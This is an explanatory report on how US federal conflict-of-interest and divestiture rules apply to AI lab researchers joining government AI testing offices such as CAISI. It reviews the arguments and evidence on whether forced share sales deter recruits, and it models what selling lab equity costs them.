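# Do strict divestiture rules deter technical experts from government AI work?

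## What must an AI expert sell to work for the US government?

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop public officials from using their office for private gain. In the United States they cover almost everyone who works for the executive branch. They have recently become relevant to researchers at companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments want to recruit these researchers to test new models, write technical standards and advise on policy. The main US office for this work is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

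Researchers at AI companies often receive part of their pay as shares or rights to shares. A government official generally cannot hold a stake in a company and also work on matters that affect it, so a researcher who joins the government may have to give up that stake, which is called divestiture. People in AI policy still debate whether this prospect keeps skilled people out, and how much it matters compared with low pay, slow hiring and political risk. The main criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not require officials to sell anything. Any duty to sell comes from other sources, and it affects some kinds of recruits more than others.

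### How companies pay in equity

Lab equity comes in several forms. A share is a piece of ownership in the company. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An employee with an option to buy at $10 gains $90 if the share is worth $100 when she uses it. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share once she has met certain conditions, usually that she still works there.

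Equity vests when it becomes the employee's own. *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel on technology staff who enter government, uses as its model a large listed company whose restricted stock units (RSUs) vest in equal quarterly parts over three years. If such a company grants an engineer 1,200 units and she resigns after eighteen months, she leaves with 600 shares and normally loses the other 600 units. The opinion sets start-ups aside because they may use RSUs more to save cash than to retain people, and because their policies are less settled.

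It also matters whether the company is public or private. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, trade on an exchange, so a holder can sell them in minutes at a known price. Someone with shares in a private company has to find a buyer or wait for the company to arrange a sale, and may need the company's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when they built up their research staff.

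A stock option or restricted stock unit creates a potential conflict of interest as soon as an employee receives it, even if it hasn't vested, according to the corporate employment volume of *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), guidance from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules across the executive branch. The potential conflict ends for any award the employee forfeits on leaving. A researcher who resigns therefore has a potential conflict only from the equity she keeps, but if she takes leave and her units continue to vest, all of her equity poses one.

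### What section 208 forbids

The central provision, which Congress enacted in 1962, is section 208 of the federal criminal code (Title 18 of the U.S. Code). Under section 208, it is a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if the employee knows that they or certain people connected to them have a financial interest in it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the technical meaning of each part of this rule with worked examples.

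Officials participate personally in a matter when they work on it directly or actively supervise a subordinate who does. Their participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not settle the outcome. Advice, a recommendation, or a single approval at a critical step can be enough, but peripheral help is not. In one of the regulation's examples, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company under investigation by her agency may still tell the investigators how many people they can hire. Technical experts are less able to limit themselves to peripheral help, since agencies recruit them for advice that influences decisions.

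A particular matter is one focused on the interests of specific persons, or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Contracts, investigations and regulations that apply only to meat-packing companies qualify, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country does not. A proposal for broad health-care reform is not a particular matter either, but implementing the part of it that caps drug prices is, because that part focuses on pharmaceutical companies.

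Testing one AI company's unreleased model would likely be a particular matter involving a specific party, while a national plan for AI in the workforce would probably be too broad to be a particular matter at all. Much of a safety institute's work falls between these two examples. A testing standard for frontier developers concerns a handful of companies, which looks very much like a discrete and identifiable class. If so, a researcher with shares in one of those companies could not help write the standard, even if it named no company.

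The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. "Direct" requires a close causal link, so an effect that occurs only through the general economy does not count. "Predictable" requires a real, not speculative, possibility of gain or loss. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant. The volume on assets in the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats an effect on a company's finances as an effect on its shareholders, so an official who owns stock cannot defend herself by arguing that the decision would not have moved the share price.

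Finally, some interests of other people count as the employee's own. The law imputes to her the interests of:

- her spouse and minor children;
- her general partner in a business;
- any organisation that she serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- anyone with whom she is negotiating about a future job, or has an arrangement for one.

AI researchers can have a conflict of interest even if they own no shares themselves. A CAISI scientist who never worked in industry has one if her husband holds options in an AI lab. If he only draws a salary there, the conflict is narrower and covers matters that would affect his job or pay. A researcher on leave from a company is still its employee, so the company's interests count as hers. The same is true if she has an agreement to return to a job there.

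Although section 208 is broad, it only bans officials from taking part in matters that would affect their financial interests. An official could legally own $5 million of stock in an AI company under section 208 if she stayed out of every particular matter that would affect that company. A note to the rule on *Prohibited financial interests* in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, states that no government-wide statute prohibits employees from holding any financial interest.

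### Where forced sales come from

A recruit can be required to sell assets in three ways, and the best known applies to people whose appointments need the Senate's consent. Such a nominee files a financial disclosure report, and the agency's ethics official must certify that it shows no unresolved conflict. The Director of the Office of Government Ethics then reviews the report and writes to the Senate committee. To pass this review, nominees sign ethics agreements, which are promises to take specific steps. The steps listed in the eCFR include divestiture, recusal, resignation from an outside post, a waiver and a certified blind trust. Nominees have little power to bargain for an alternative to divestiture, because a Senate committee can also make it a condition of confirmation. They normally have three months from the agreement, or from confirmation, to do what they promised, though the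 ethics office can extend the period for unusual hardship.

Ethics officials can also ask lower-ranking staff who file disclosure reports to sign such agreements. For an ordinary recruit, though, the most important rule is section 2635.403 of title 5 of the federal regulations, which lets an agency forbid an individual employee to hold a financial interest if it finds a substantial conflict. The agency can make that finding if the employee would have to withdraw from matters so central to her job that she could not do it properly, or if her withdrawal would hurt the agency's mission because nobody else could readily take over the work.

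The eCFR gives the example of an Air Force employee who owns $33,778 of stock in an aircraft-engine maker and is up for promotion to a post developing a new fighter. The agency may make him sell the stock before he gets the post. A machine-learning researcher who joins CAISI with shares in her former employer, a leading lab, would be in much the same position. If her job is to evaluate frontier models, withdrawing from work on that lab's models would remove a large part of it, and withdrawing from work on standards for all such models would remove more. The second ground for requiring a sale also applies most strongly in a small office with few specialists. Because the duty to sell depends on the job as much as on the asset, a colleague hired to study, say, AI in agriculture might keep identical shares without objection from the ethics office.

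The remaining source of divestiture requirements is a rule covering a whole agency or a category of its staff. An agency may ban a class of holdings if it determines that they would lead a reasonable person to question its impartiality. A regulator might bar all its employees from owning stock in the firms it regulates. The agency can extend the ban to spouses and minor children if it shows a suitable link to the work of the service. These rules apply to everyone they cover, whatever their individual duties, and they differ between agencies, so the same researcher could face a flat ban at one agency and a case-by-case judgement at another.

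When an agency orders a sale under either of these powers, it must give the employee a reasonable time to complete it, considering how easily the asset can be sold. The limit is 90 days except in cases of unusual hardship. The drafters plainly had marketable assets in mind. Ninety days is ample time to sell Alphabet stock, but it may be no help to an employee whose shares can be sold only during periods set by the company. Until the sale is complete, the employee must stay out of the matters concerned.

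### The small-holding exemptions

Congress allowed the Office of Government Ethics to exempt interests too remote or too small to affect an official's integrity. Diversified mutual funds are exempt whatever their value, so an official may own an ordinary index fund that contains technology companies. For stock in individual companies, the exemptions depend on the type of matter and on the combined holdings of the employee, spouse and minor children:

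| Type of matter | Most the family may hold |
|---|---|
| A specific party is involved, such as a bidder for a contract | $15,000 in all affected companies together |
| Specific parties are involved, but the family's stock is also in affected companies that are not parties | $25,000 in all affected companies together |
| A general rule for a class of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
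| Any matter affecting a sector fund's holdings in its own sector | $50,000 in all funds concentrating on that sector |

The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example close to AI policy. A Commerce Department employee who is helping to draft export rules for portable computers owns $17,000 of stock in one computer maker and $20,000 in another. She may keep working on the rules because neither holding exceeds $25,000 and the total is below $50,000.

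These sums are small compared with technology pay, and inflation has eroded them. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000, where it remained in July 2026. The agency's rulemaking page, *Public Participation Opportunities*, lists no amendment of the limits under way.

The dollar limits hardly matter for staff of private labs, because the exemptions for individual stocks cover only publicly traded securities. Company stock meets that definition only if it is registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and trades on a US exchange. The Office of Government Ethics says unlisted shares do not qualify "regardless of their value". The Commerce employee with $37,000 in two listed companies may therefore help write the rule, but a colleague with $1,000 of private stock in an affected company would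 need a waiver.

A stock-market listing would solve only part of the problem. Even at a public company, options and RSUs do not count as securities under the exemption rules, because they are not yet ownership of the stock. The exemption can apply to shares the holder has acquired by exercising an option.

### Recusal, waivers and the tax certificate

An official with a conflict and no exemption has alternatives to selling. The simplest is recusal, or staying out of the matter. Legally, the official has to do little more than not participate and tell whoever assigns the work, though ethics officials may ask for a written statement.

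A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. The official responsible for the appointment can grant one in advance if the employee fully discloses the interest and the official finds it too small to be likely to compromise the employee's work for the government. That test is hard to meet for someone whose lab equity is most of what she owns. A more generous test is available to federal advisory committee members who serve as special government employees, which are temporary appointments of no more than 130 days in a year. They can qualify if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The U.S. Code requires agencies to release either kind of waiver to the public on request, with some redactions.

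For those who do sell, a certificate of divestiture softens the tax bill. It lets an official postpone capital gains tax on a sale that conflict rules make reasonably necessary, provided she reinvests the proceeds within 60 days in US government debt or diversified funds. The regulation gives recruitment as one of its purposes: lightening the tax burden helps the executive branch to attract and keep highly qualified people. The relief has gaps that matter for lab staff, all of them set out in the eCFR:

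- Special government employees cannot have a certificate.
- The certificate covers capital gains only. In one example, a Commerce Department employee must sell stock that he acquired through employee options, and because tax law treats his gain as ordinary income, he gets no relief.
- The official must obtain the certificate before the sale. A nominee in another example sells straight after her confirmation hearing, out of eagerness to comply, and loses the benefit for good.

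Even after selling all her shares in a company, an official may face limits on work involving it. For a year after leaving the company, she generally has what the ethics rules call a covered relationship with it. If the company is a party to a matter and a reasonable person would question her impartiality, she needs authorisation to take part.

Section 209 of the same criminal code bars executive-branch employees from accepting salary, or any supplement to it, from anyone other than the US government as compensation for their government work. It also bars outsiders from paying them such compensation. Special government employees and unpaid officials are exempt. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2026 that restricted stock units (RSUs) earned before government service can in principle keep vesting during it.

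A company can help a departing researcher by speeding up vesting so that she can sell all her equity before joining the government, but the ban on outside pay in section 209 complicates this. The Office of Government Ethics tells ethics officials to check whether the company speeds up vesting under an existing policy that treats people entering government no better than anyone else. If it made a special arrangement worth more than $10,000, she may have to stay out of matters involving the company for two years. Speeding up vesting after she takes office can also raise a problem under section 209. Early payment of equity that has already vested raises neither problem, because she was entitled to it anyway.

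### What each kind of recruit faces

Section 208 applies to special government employees as fully as to permanent staff. Those who sit on advisory committees get an exemption for general matters that affect their outside employer, but it does not cover stock in that employer. University staff on leave may similarly work on general rules that affect their university as one of many, but this exemption does not cover equity in an AI lab that a professor got from consulting or a sabbatical in industry. Section 208 also applies to researchers whom a university lends to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

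| Recruit | What could force a sale of lab equity | Main alternatives to a sale | Certificate of divestiture | Pay from an outside employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed appointee | Ethics agreement, Senate committee, agency finding or agency rule | Recusal or waiver, if ethics officials and the committee accept it | Yes, if obtained before the sale | Barred as compensation for government work |
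| Ordinary CAISI employee | Agency finding of substantial conflict, or any agency rule that applies | Recusal, if the job still makes sense without the excluded work; waiver | Yes, if obtained before the sale | Barred as compensation for government work |
| Special government employee | Agency finding or agency rule; narrow, temporary duties may make a finding less likely | Recusal; waiver, with an easier test on advisory committees | No | Section 209 does not apply |
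| Borrowed university researcher | Agency finding or agency rule, if the researcher personally holds lab equity | Recusal or waiver; the university exemption does not cover lab equity | Depends on whether the loan takes the form of a federal appointment | The university may keep paying under the terms of the loan |

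## Who says the rules keep experts out, and who disagrees?

Critics argue that divestiture rules burden the best-qualified candidates most. The people who best understand the newest AI models are mostly those who recently helped build them, and their employers paid them partly in shares. If the government hires such a person to test frontier models, recusal would leave her with little to do, so she has to sell her shares. The sale is permanent, even though the post may last only a year or two.

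### What the critics rely on

The fullest recent case that the rules keep experts out is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. LawAI studied how the government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks during an AI emergency, such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. It called conflict-of-interest rules "steep barriers", especially for people from the private sector, and listed them among the main obstacles, along with security clearances, weak hiring capacity and clashing incentives.

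LawAI expects experts to be "loath to divest" for a short period of service. It also expects them to keep their outside jobs, which makes the conflict of interest worse because they may steer government business towards those employers. LawAI thinks special government employee status, which has looser rules on outside pay, would solve only part of the problem. LawAI also worries about the period after service. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read the rules to mean that staff who work substantially on a matter in government cannot work on it again at the university.

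LawAI based this on legal analysis and interviews with practitioners in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. It gives no count of experts who turned down a post, so its claim that they would be "loath to divest" is a prediction. The prediction also concerns emergency service of at most 130 days, and someone joining CAISI for two years has more reason to agree to sell their holdings.

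Other proposals mention equity only in passing. After longer remarks on slow hiring and low pay, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says in a single sentence that top researchers may hold equity in private companies, "further complicating their employment by the government". It gives no example or figure.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, names three barriers to hiring AI experts: burdensome procedures, uncompetitive pay, and unattractive jobs in a bureaucracy shaped by diversity programmes. Ethics rules are not one of the three, but the opening summary lists divestment rules alongside pay caps and slow hiring. Under the third barrier, Mahmood also writes that industry experts are "often hesitant"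 to join because they would lose income and have to divest most of their equity in private technology companies. The only source cited for this is the federal ethics regulation, which sets out what officials must do and is not evidence of how researchers react. "Most of their equity" also overstates what the law usually requires of ordinary staff.

Accounts of real people changing course are rarer. In *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump’s Silicon Valley backers joining government*, Albergotti (2024) reported for the news site Semafor that divestiture was hindering talks between technology figures and the incoming administration. Albergotti cited the difficulty of selling start-up shares and the limits many venture capital funds face on their operations if a key partner leaves.

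Albergotti's main example was Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund and chairman of the defence company Anduril. Three people told Albergotti that Stephens was being considered for a senior Defense Department post. Days later, a seat on an advisory board looked more likely, and one person cited his investments as a factor. Stephens declined to comment. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person, and few AI researchers have a venture partner's holdings or obligations.

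*Federal Ethics Rules and Their Impacts on Recruiting and Retaining Federal Science* (Peña, Mineiro and Whelan, 2014) is the closest thing to a study of technical staff. Working for the White House science office, Peña and colleagues reviewed earlier writing and interviewed 28 people, including ethics officials, personnel officers and current and former federal employees. Earlier claims of deterrence rested mostly on anecdote, and no rigorous study covered the whole government. Many interviewees thought the rules might be hindering recruitment but disagreed about how much, and Peña and colleagues called the size of the effect unclear.

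They distinguished people who cannot sell from people who choose not to. Recruits from industry may be unable to divest because a start-up controls their stock options. Temporary staff, such as those on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, may be able to sell but see no point in doing so for a short posting. More time to sell could help the industry recruits but would do little for the temporary staff.

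### A complaint from 1960

The worry is much older than the AI industry. In 1960 a committee of New York City lawyers published a book on federal conflict-of-interest law. O'Reilly's review of the book, also titled *Conflict of Interest and Federal Service* (1960), explained that under a literal reading of the ban on outside pay, a business recruit risked jail unless he gave up his stock options and pension rights. O'Reilly feared that overly strict rules would discourage people from serving. Senator Jacob Javits introduced the committee's bill that February. Its preamble, in the Congressional Record's *Executive Conflict of Interest Act of 1960* (1960), gave the law two aims, protecting the government's integrity and helping it recruit and keep the people it needs.

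In his *Special Message to the Congress on Conflict-of-Interest Legislation*, President Kennedy (1961) argued that the existing statutes were both too strict and too loose. Read literally, they made it a crime for a postal clerk to help his mother file a routine claim for a tax refund, but they let a Cabinet officer lobby an independent agency to give a business associate a valuable television licence. Kennedy wrote that the laws created "wholly unnecessary obstacles to recruiting qualified people", especially part-time experts. For instance, a practising lawyer could hardly take a part-time government post without breaking the law through his firm's other cases.

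These complaints were about bans on outside work and pay. But Kennedy welcomed the Senate's initiative in making appointees sell conflicting holdings, and he promised general standards of his own. His message is therefore weak support for arguments against divestiture.

Congress rewrote the conflict-of-interest statutes in 1962. The new law let officials stay in a former employer's pension and stock-bonus plans, and it exempted temporary experts from the ban on outside pay. Attorney General Robert Kennedy predicted that it would significantly expand the pool of talent. The present rules therefore already include exceptions meant to help recruitment.

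The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Crandon v. United States* (1990), a case about outside pay rather than forced sales. Boeing had paid lump sums to five executives before they left for government posts in 1981 and 1982, to reduce their financial loss. The Court held that the ban on outside pay did not cover payments made before government employment began. It quoted Kennedy on recruitment as one reason for not reading the ban more broadly, but declined to approve or disapprove of the payments.

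The lawsuit over Boeing's payments to officials provides some rare figures. Paisley, an executive who became an assistant secretary of the Navy, estimated his loss at about $825,000, including $77,000 in lost stock options. Boeing paid him $183,000. Crandon, a computer scientist, estimated a loss of $150,000 and received $40,000. The five estimates total about $1.5 million, of which Boeing covered roughly a third. All five took the jobs anyway, so some experienced people will accept a large loss to serve. But because the lawsuit concerned payments to officials, it could not include people who stayed at Boeing.

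### The case for strict rules

Kennedy's message also contains the main opposing argument, that a public servant owes the government "undivided loyalty". The New York lawyers, whom the Supreme Court quoted at length, gave three reasons to fear letting someone else pay an official: the outside payer can threaten to cut off the money, the official may favour the payer even without pressure, and colleagues and the public will suspect influence even if there is none.

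The lawyers were writing about salaries, but their reasons also apply to lab equity. A researcher with shares in a lab gains when the lab prospers, which gives her a motive to go easy on its models even if nobody asks her to. If the company must also approve any sale, it keeps some power over her wealth while she is in office. This bias would be hard to spot because testing a model involves many small judgements about what to test and which results are worrying. Conflict rules therefore apply before anyone does wrong. In *Crandon* the Court noted that good faith, full disclosure and excellent work do not excuse taking a forbidden payment.

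Public trust is a separate concern, since the Court has held that democracy works only if people have faith in those who govern. An AI testing office also needs the trust of the companies whose models it examines. A lab might hesitate to give an unreleased model to an evaluator who owns shares in its main competitor, so looser rules could help the office recruit experts but reduce its access to models.

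Deterrence can even look like a benefit. Someone who will not sell her shares to take public office arguably puts money ahead of public service, and the government may be better off without her. The Department of Energy's *Ethics for Hiring Managers* reflects a similar attitude, that applicants should expect to put public service first and divest immediately. This argument works best for publicly traded shares, because their owners can choose to sell. If a researcher's company forbids her to sell, keeping her shares does not show that she puts money first. Wanting to keep shares that may rise in value is also poor evidence that she would misuse her office.

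Some lawmakers think the rules are too weak. Warren and Stansbury (2025) set out a bill on special government employees in *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*. The two Democrats, a senator and a representative, say there are roughly 40,000 of these officials, about 97% of them on advisory committees. They worry most about the remainder who do senior policy work while keeping outside jobs. They cite David Sacks, a venture capital founder who advised the President on AI, and Elon Musk. Albergotti had expected Musk to work from outside government, but Musk became a special government employee and kept his companies.

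The bill would make several changes:

- Standard ethics rules would apply from an official's 61st day in government, and the rules on outside pay after the 130th.
- The Office of Government Ethics would have to agree to most conflict-of-interest waivers.
- The public could see most waivers and financial disclosures without asking for them, except those of ordinary advisory committee members.
- Owners and leaders of billion-dollar companies could not deal officially with agencies that regulate their company or have contracts with it, again with an exception for ordinary committee members.

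Warren and Stansbury write that special government employees are "rarely required to recuse or divest" in practice, while LawAI expects divestiture to deter them. Both could be right because section 208 covers only particular matters, so the rules may be loosest for powerful generalists and tightest for the technical staff a safety institute needs.

Both camps also object to advisers who escape the scrutiny that officials face. Albergotti warns of "a kind of shadow layer" of them, and Warren and Stansbury cite the investor Carl Icahn, who advised President Trump without becoming a government employee. Albergotti would allow more leeway for people with complicated finances, whereas Warren and Stansbury would tighten the terms on which such people serve.

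### How good is the evidence?

| Source | People concerned | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| LawAI | Outside experts in an AI emergency | Expert judgement, from interviews and legal analysis |
| Mahmood; Federation of American Scientists | AI experts in general | Expert judgement, with no data on behaviour |
| Albergotti | Investors and founders | Anecdote from unnamed sources |
| Peña and colleagues | Federal scientists and engineers | Expert judgement on both sides, from 28 interviews |
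| U.S. Supreme Court in *Crandon* | Five Boeing executives | Observed behaviour, but only of people who joined |
| Kennedy | Federal officials in general | Expert judgement on both sides |
| Warren and Stansbury | Special government employees | Anecdote, from named cases |

Peña and colleagues found only two surveys, both of researchers at the National Institutes of Health, who thought that their agency's rules hurt recruitment but seemed to strengthen the integrity of research. None of the sources compares candidates who would have to sell shares with similar candidates who would not, and none documents an AI evaluator favouring a company because they owned its shares. The missing evidence is a bigger problem for the critics, because only evidence of behaviour can settle their claim about how people behave. The defenders' case rests partly on appearances and on preventing harm before it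 occurs, so it depends less on documented favouritism.

### Four different claims

Critics who say that the rules keep experts out may mean any of four things, and the evidence for one may not support another.

People who say the rules keep experts out may mean that fewer experts apply, as with Mahmood's hesitant experts. People who never apply leave no record, so finding them means asking researchers still at the labs. A large number of applicants doesn't show whether the rules deter people with lab equity. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month of Tech Force, a federal programme for technologists, but not how many came from people with such equity.

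Second, more candidates may refuse offers or withdraw once they learn what they must sell. Stephens is the closest example. This claim should be the easiest to check, because agencies know who turned them down and can ask why.

A more serious claim is that the government ends up with weaker staff. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the accumulated restrictions on presidential appointees under President Obama deterred many of the most experienced and qualified candidates. But fewer applicants don't necessarily mean worse hires. If fifty capable people want one CAISI post, losing five of them may do no harm, unless those five are the only ones who have trained a frontier model.

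The rules may also slow the hiring of people who are willing to comply. LawAI notes that special government employee status may not shorten hiring or reduce the work of ethics offices, since these officials often have complicated outside interests. Delay matters most in an emergency, but even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. An ethics review may add no time if it runs alongside that process, but it adds its full length if it begins only after the offer.

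## What does a forced sale cost a lab researcher?

None of the critics estimates how much a researcher loses by selling her shares. A few assumptions are enough to estimate the loss, which ranges from nothing to many millions of dollars, depending mostly on how fast she expects the shares to grow in value.

### Building up the cost

Take a researcher who leaves a lab for a two-year post at CAISI with vested shares worth V. If she kept them, she would expect them to grow by a proportion g over her term, to V(1 + g). If she has to sell, she may get less than the going price, because few buyers can take private shares at short notice. Call that discount s. She puts the remaining V(1 − s) into something the ethics rules permit, such as an index fund, where it grows by r. She may also leave behind unvested equity that would have been worth U by the end of the term. Her cost before tax is then:

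Cost = V(1 + g) − V(1 − s)(1 + r) + U

Suppose V is $2 million, g is 50%, r and s are both 10%, and U is $1 million. If she kept her shares, they would grow to $3 million. Selling them raises $1.8 million, which grows to $1.98 million, so she is $1.02 million behind. Losing her unvested equity as well brings her total loss to $2.02 million.

She would lose that $1 million of unvested equity by leaving the lab for any job, including one at a university or a charity. A rival lab might replace it with a grant of its own, but that difference comes from what employers can pay rather than from the ethics rules. The forced sale accounts for only $1.02 million of the $2.02 million total, so attributing the full amount to the ethics rules roughly doubles their effect.

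Of the $1.02 million, $800,000 comes from her expectation that the lab shares will beat the replacement by 40 percentage points. The other $220,000 is the discount plus the return she would have earned on that money. The table varies the expected 40-point gap and the discount. It keeps the $2 million of shares and the 10% return fixed and leaves out unvested equity.

| Expected growth of the lab shares over the term | Cost with no discount | Cost with a 10% discount |
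|---|---|---|
| −20% | Gain of $0.60 million | Gain of $0.38 million |
| 10% | Nothing | $0.22 million |
| 50% | $0.80 million | $1.02 million |
| 200% | $3.80 million | $4.02 million |

Two million dollars is a modest holding by the standards of the leading labs. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when the company listed in November 2026, or about $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to a typical researcher's holding, since early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. The cost of selling rises in proportion to V, so someone with $44 million who expected 50% growth would put it at $17.6 million even without a discount.

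### Why a sale at a fair price costs nothing

If g equals r, and s and U are both zero, the cost is zero. The researcher has exchanged one asset for another with the same value and expected growth. She may later regret the sale or be glad of it, depending on how the shares perform.

A researcher who sells $2 million of shares receives $2 million, so the value of the shares is not the size of her sacrifice, though critics often treat it that way. The sale can deter her only if at least one of four things is true: she is more optimistic about the shares than the buyers are, her company won't let her sell, she can sell only at a discount, or the sale brings forward a tax bill.

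Even at a fair price, g may be somewhat higher than r, because investors expect a better return on a risky share than on a government bond as compensation for the risk. But much of the risk in a single company's shares earns no extra return, since investors can avoid it by spreading their money across many companies.

Spreading her money across investments can be worth a lot to the researcher. Suppose her $2 million in shares has an even chance of growing to $5 million or shrinking to $1 million. The average is $3 million, the same 50% growth as in the worked example. If these shares are all she owns, and halving her wealth would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her, she should value the gamble the same as a certain $2.24 million. Selling at full price and earning a safe 10% gives her $2.2 million, so the sale costs her about $36,000, compared with $800,000 under the formula.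 A researcher with a lot of other savings could be less cautious, and her cost would be closer to the formula's figure.

Employees of AI companies have reason to worry about concentrated holdings. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, went public in 2026, and its shares fell sharply over the next six months. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* pointed out that staff who kept their shares suffered along with outside investors.

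Unlike ordinary investors, lab researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so their optimism may rest on knowledge that the market lacks. If a researcher rightly expects 50% growth while buyers expect 10%, the price is too low and the sale costs her $800,000.

This argument has some merit, particularly for private companies, which publish little. But the advantage fades, because a researcher who leaves for government stops seeing new results, and what she already knew soon reaches the market through product launches and revenue figures. She may also know that a model is good without knowing what the company is worth, which depends on competitors, computing costs and regulation. Employees may expect high growth simply because they believe in their employer. A mistaken belief in 50% growth deters her from joining government just as much as a correct one. But whether she is right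 matters to the ethics office, because an official who has private reasons to expect a large gain from a company's shares has a stronger conflict of interest than one who thinks they are fairly priced.

Professional valuations of Anthropic's shares vary so widely that a forced sale could prove either a gain or a loss. Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks*, reported that an analyst at the research firm Morningstar valued the shares at $92 each, with an optimistic case of $188. They traded above $110 at the start of December. A researcher who sold $2 million of shares at $110 and earned a total of 10% on the proceeds by the end of her term would be about $530,000 better off for having sold if the shares fell to $92, or about $1.2 million worse off if they rose to $188.

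### What sellers gave up in 2025 and 2026

Anyone who sold shares in the two best-known labs during 2025 missed a very large rise in their value. The rise is usually measured by comparing company valuations, which overstates the gain to shareholders. When a company issues new shares, its valuation rises by the cash investors pay in, but each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the company.

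The value of OpenAI's existing shares rose by at most 46% between October 2025 and March 2026. A share sale in October valued the company at $500 billion (Fortune, 2025). The March valuation was $852 billion, but that included $122 billion of new investment, so the existing shares were worth at most $730 billion.

Prices per share correct for this dilution. The private funding-round prices below come from two pages on the share marketplace Forge, *Anthropic stock* and *OpenAI stock*. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, according to a Chinese market notice, 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so the table divides its earlier prices by ten. The last column shows what $1 million of shares sold on each date would later have been worth if kept. It values Anthropic shares at $110 each on 1 December 2026 and OpenAI shares at $954.70 each, Forge's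 estimate, on 13 October 2026.

| Company and date | Price per share | Company valuation | Later value of $1 million of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion | $19.6 million |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion | $7.8 million |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion | $4.2 million |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion | $1.9 million |
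| Anthropic, offer price, 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | About $1.5 trillion | $1.3 million |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $306.86 | $300 billion | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | About $499 (estimate) | $500 billion | $1.9 million |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $687.69 | $852 billion | $1.4 million |

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the offer price and valuation for Anthropic's listing, and *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the December price. Between March 2025 and the listing, Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold and its share price about 15-fold. The most recent figure for OpenAI is the $1.25 trillion valuation in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), about 6% above the company value implied by Forge's October estimate.

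These prices are only a guide to what employees could have got. In the funding rounds, investors bought preferred shares, which pay out ahead of ordinary shares if the company is wound up, so an employee's ordinary shares may have been worth less. Forge's OpenAI estimates are based on few trades.

A researcher who sold $1 million of Anthropic shares in March 2025 and earned 10% a year elsewhere would be about $18.4 million behind by December 2026. That figure depends on hindsight, so it is not the expected cost of a sale. The investors who set the price in March 2025 did not expect a twenty-fold rise, or they would have bid far more. A fair price can still allow for a small chance of such a rise. For example, if investors saw a 4% chance that the shares would reach twenty times their price, and expected them to lose about 69% on average otherwise, their expected return would be 10%, the same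 as for the replacement fund in the worked example.

Some of the possible bad outcomes were visible at the time. In March 2026 the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, wrote that this could be devastating for the company's investors, although some of them expected little harm. Anyone who held shares through that spring took a real risk, and the gain by May was partly a reward for it. Choosing these two companies as examples also introduces bias, since they attract attention because they did so well.

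The advantage of holding shares over selling them is less clear over short periods. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. By late November they were at about $82, according to EconoTimes, and a week later they were above $110 again, so whether selling that month looked better than holding depended on the day.

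Past gains may still deter people. A researcher who has watched colleagues sell early and miss large gains may expect similar gains over the next two years, whatever the current price implies. An ethics office probably couldn't change that expectation, which would raise g in her own calculation.

### When employees are able to sell

The formula assumes there is a buyer. Until November 2026, employees of both companies depended mostly on tender offers, in which a company lets its staff sell a limited amount of stock at a set price. OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was open to current and former employees who had held their shares for at least two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). The next sale came in August 2026, when OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to the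 Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

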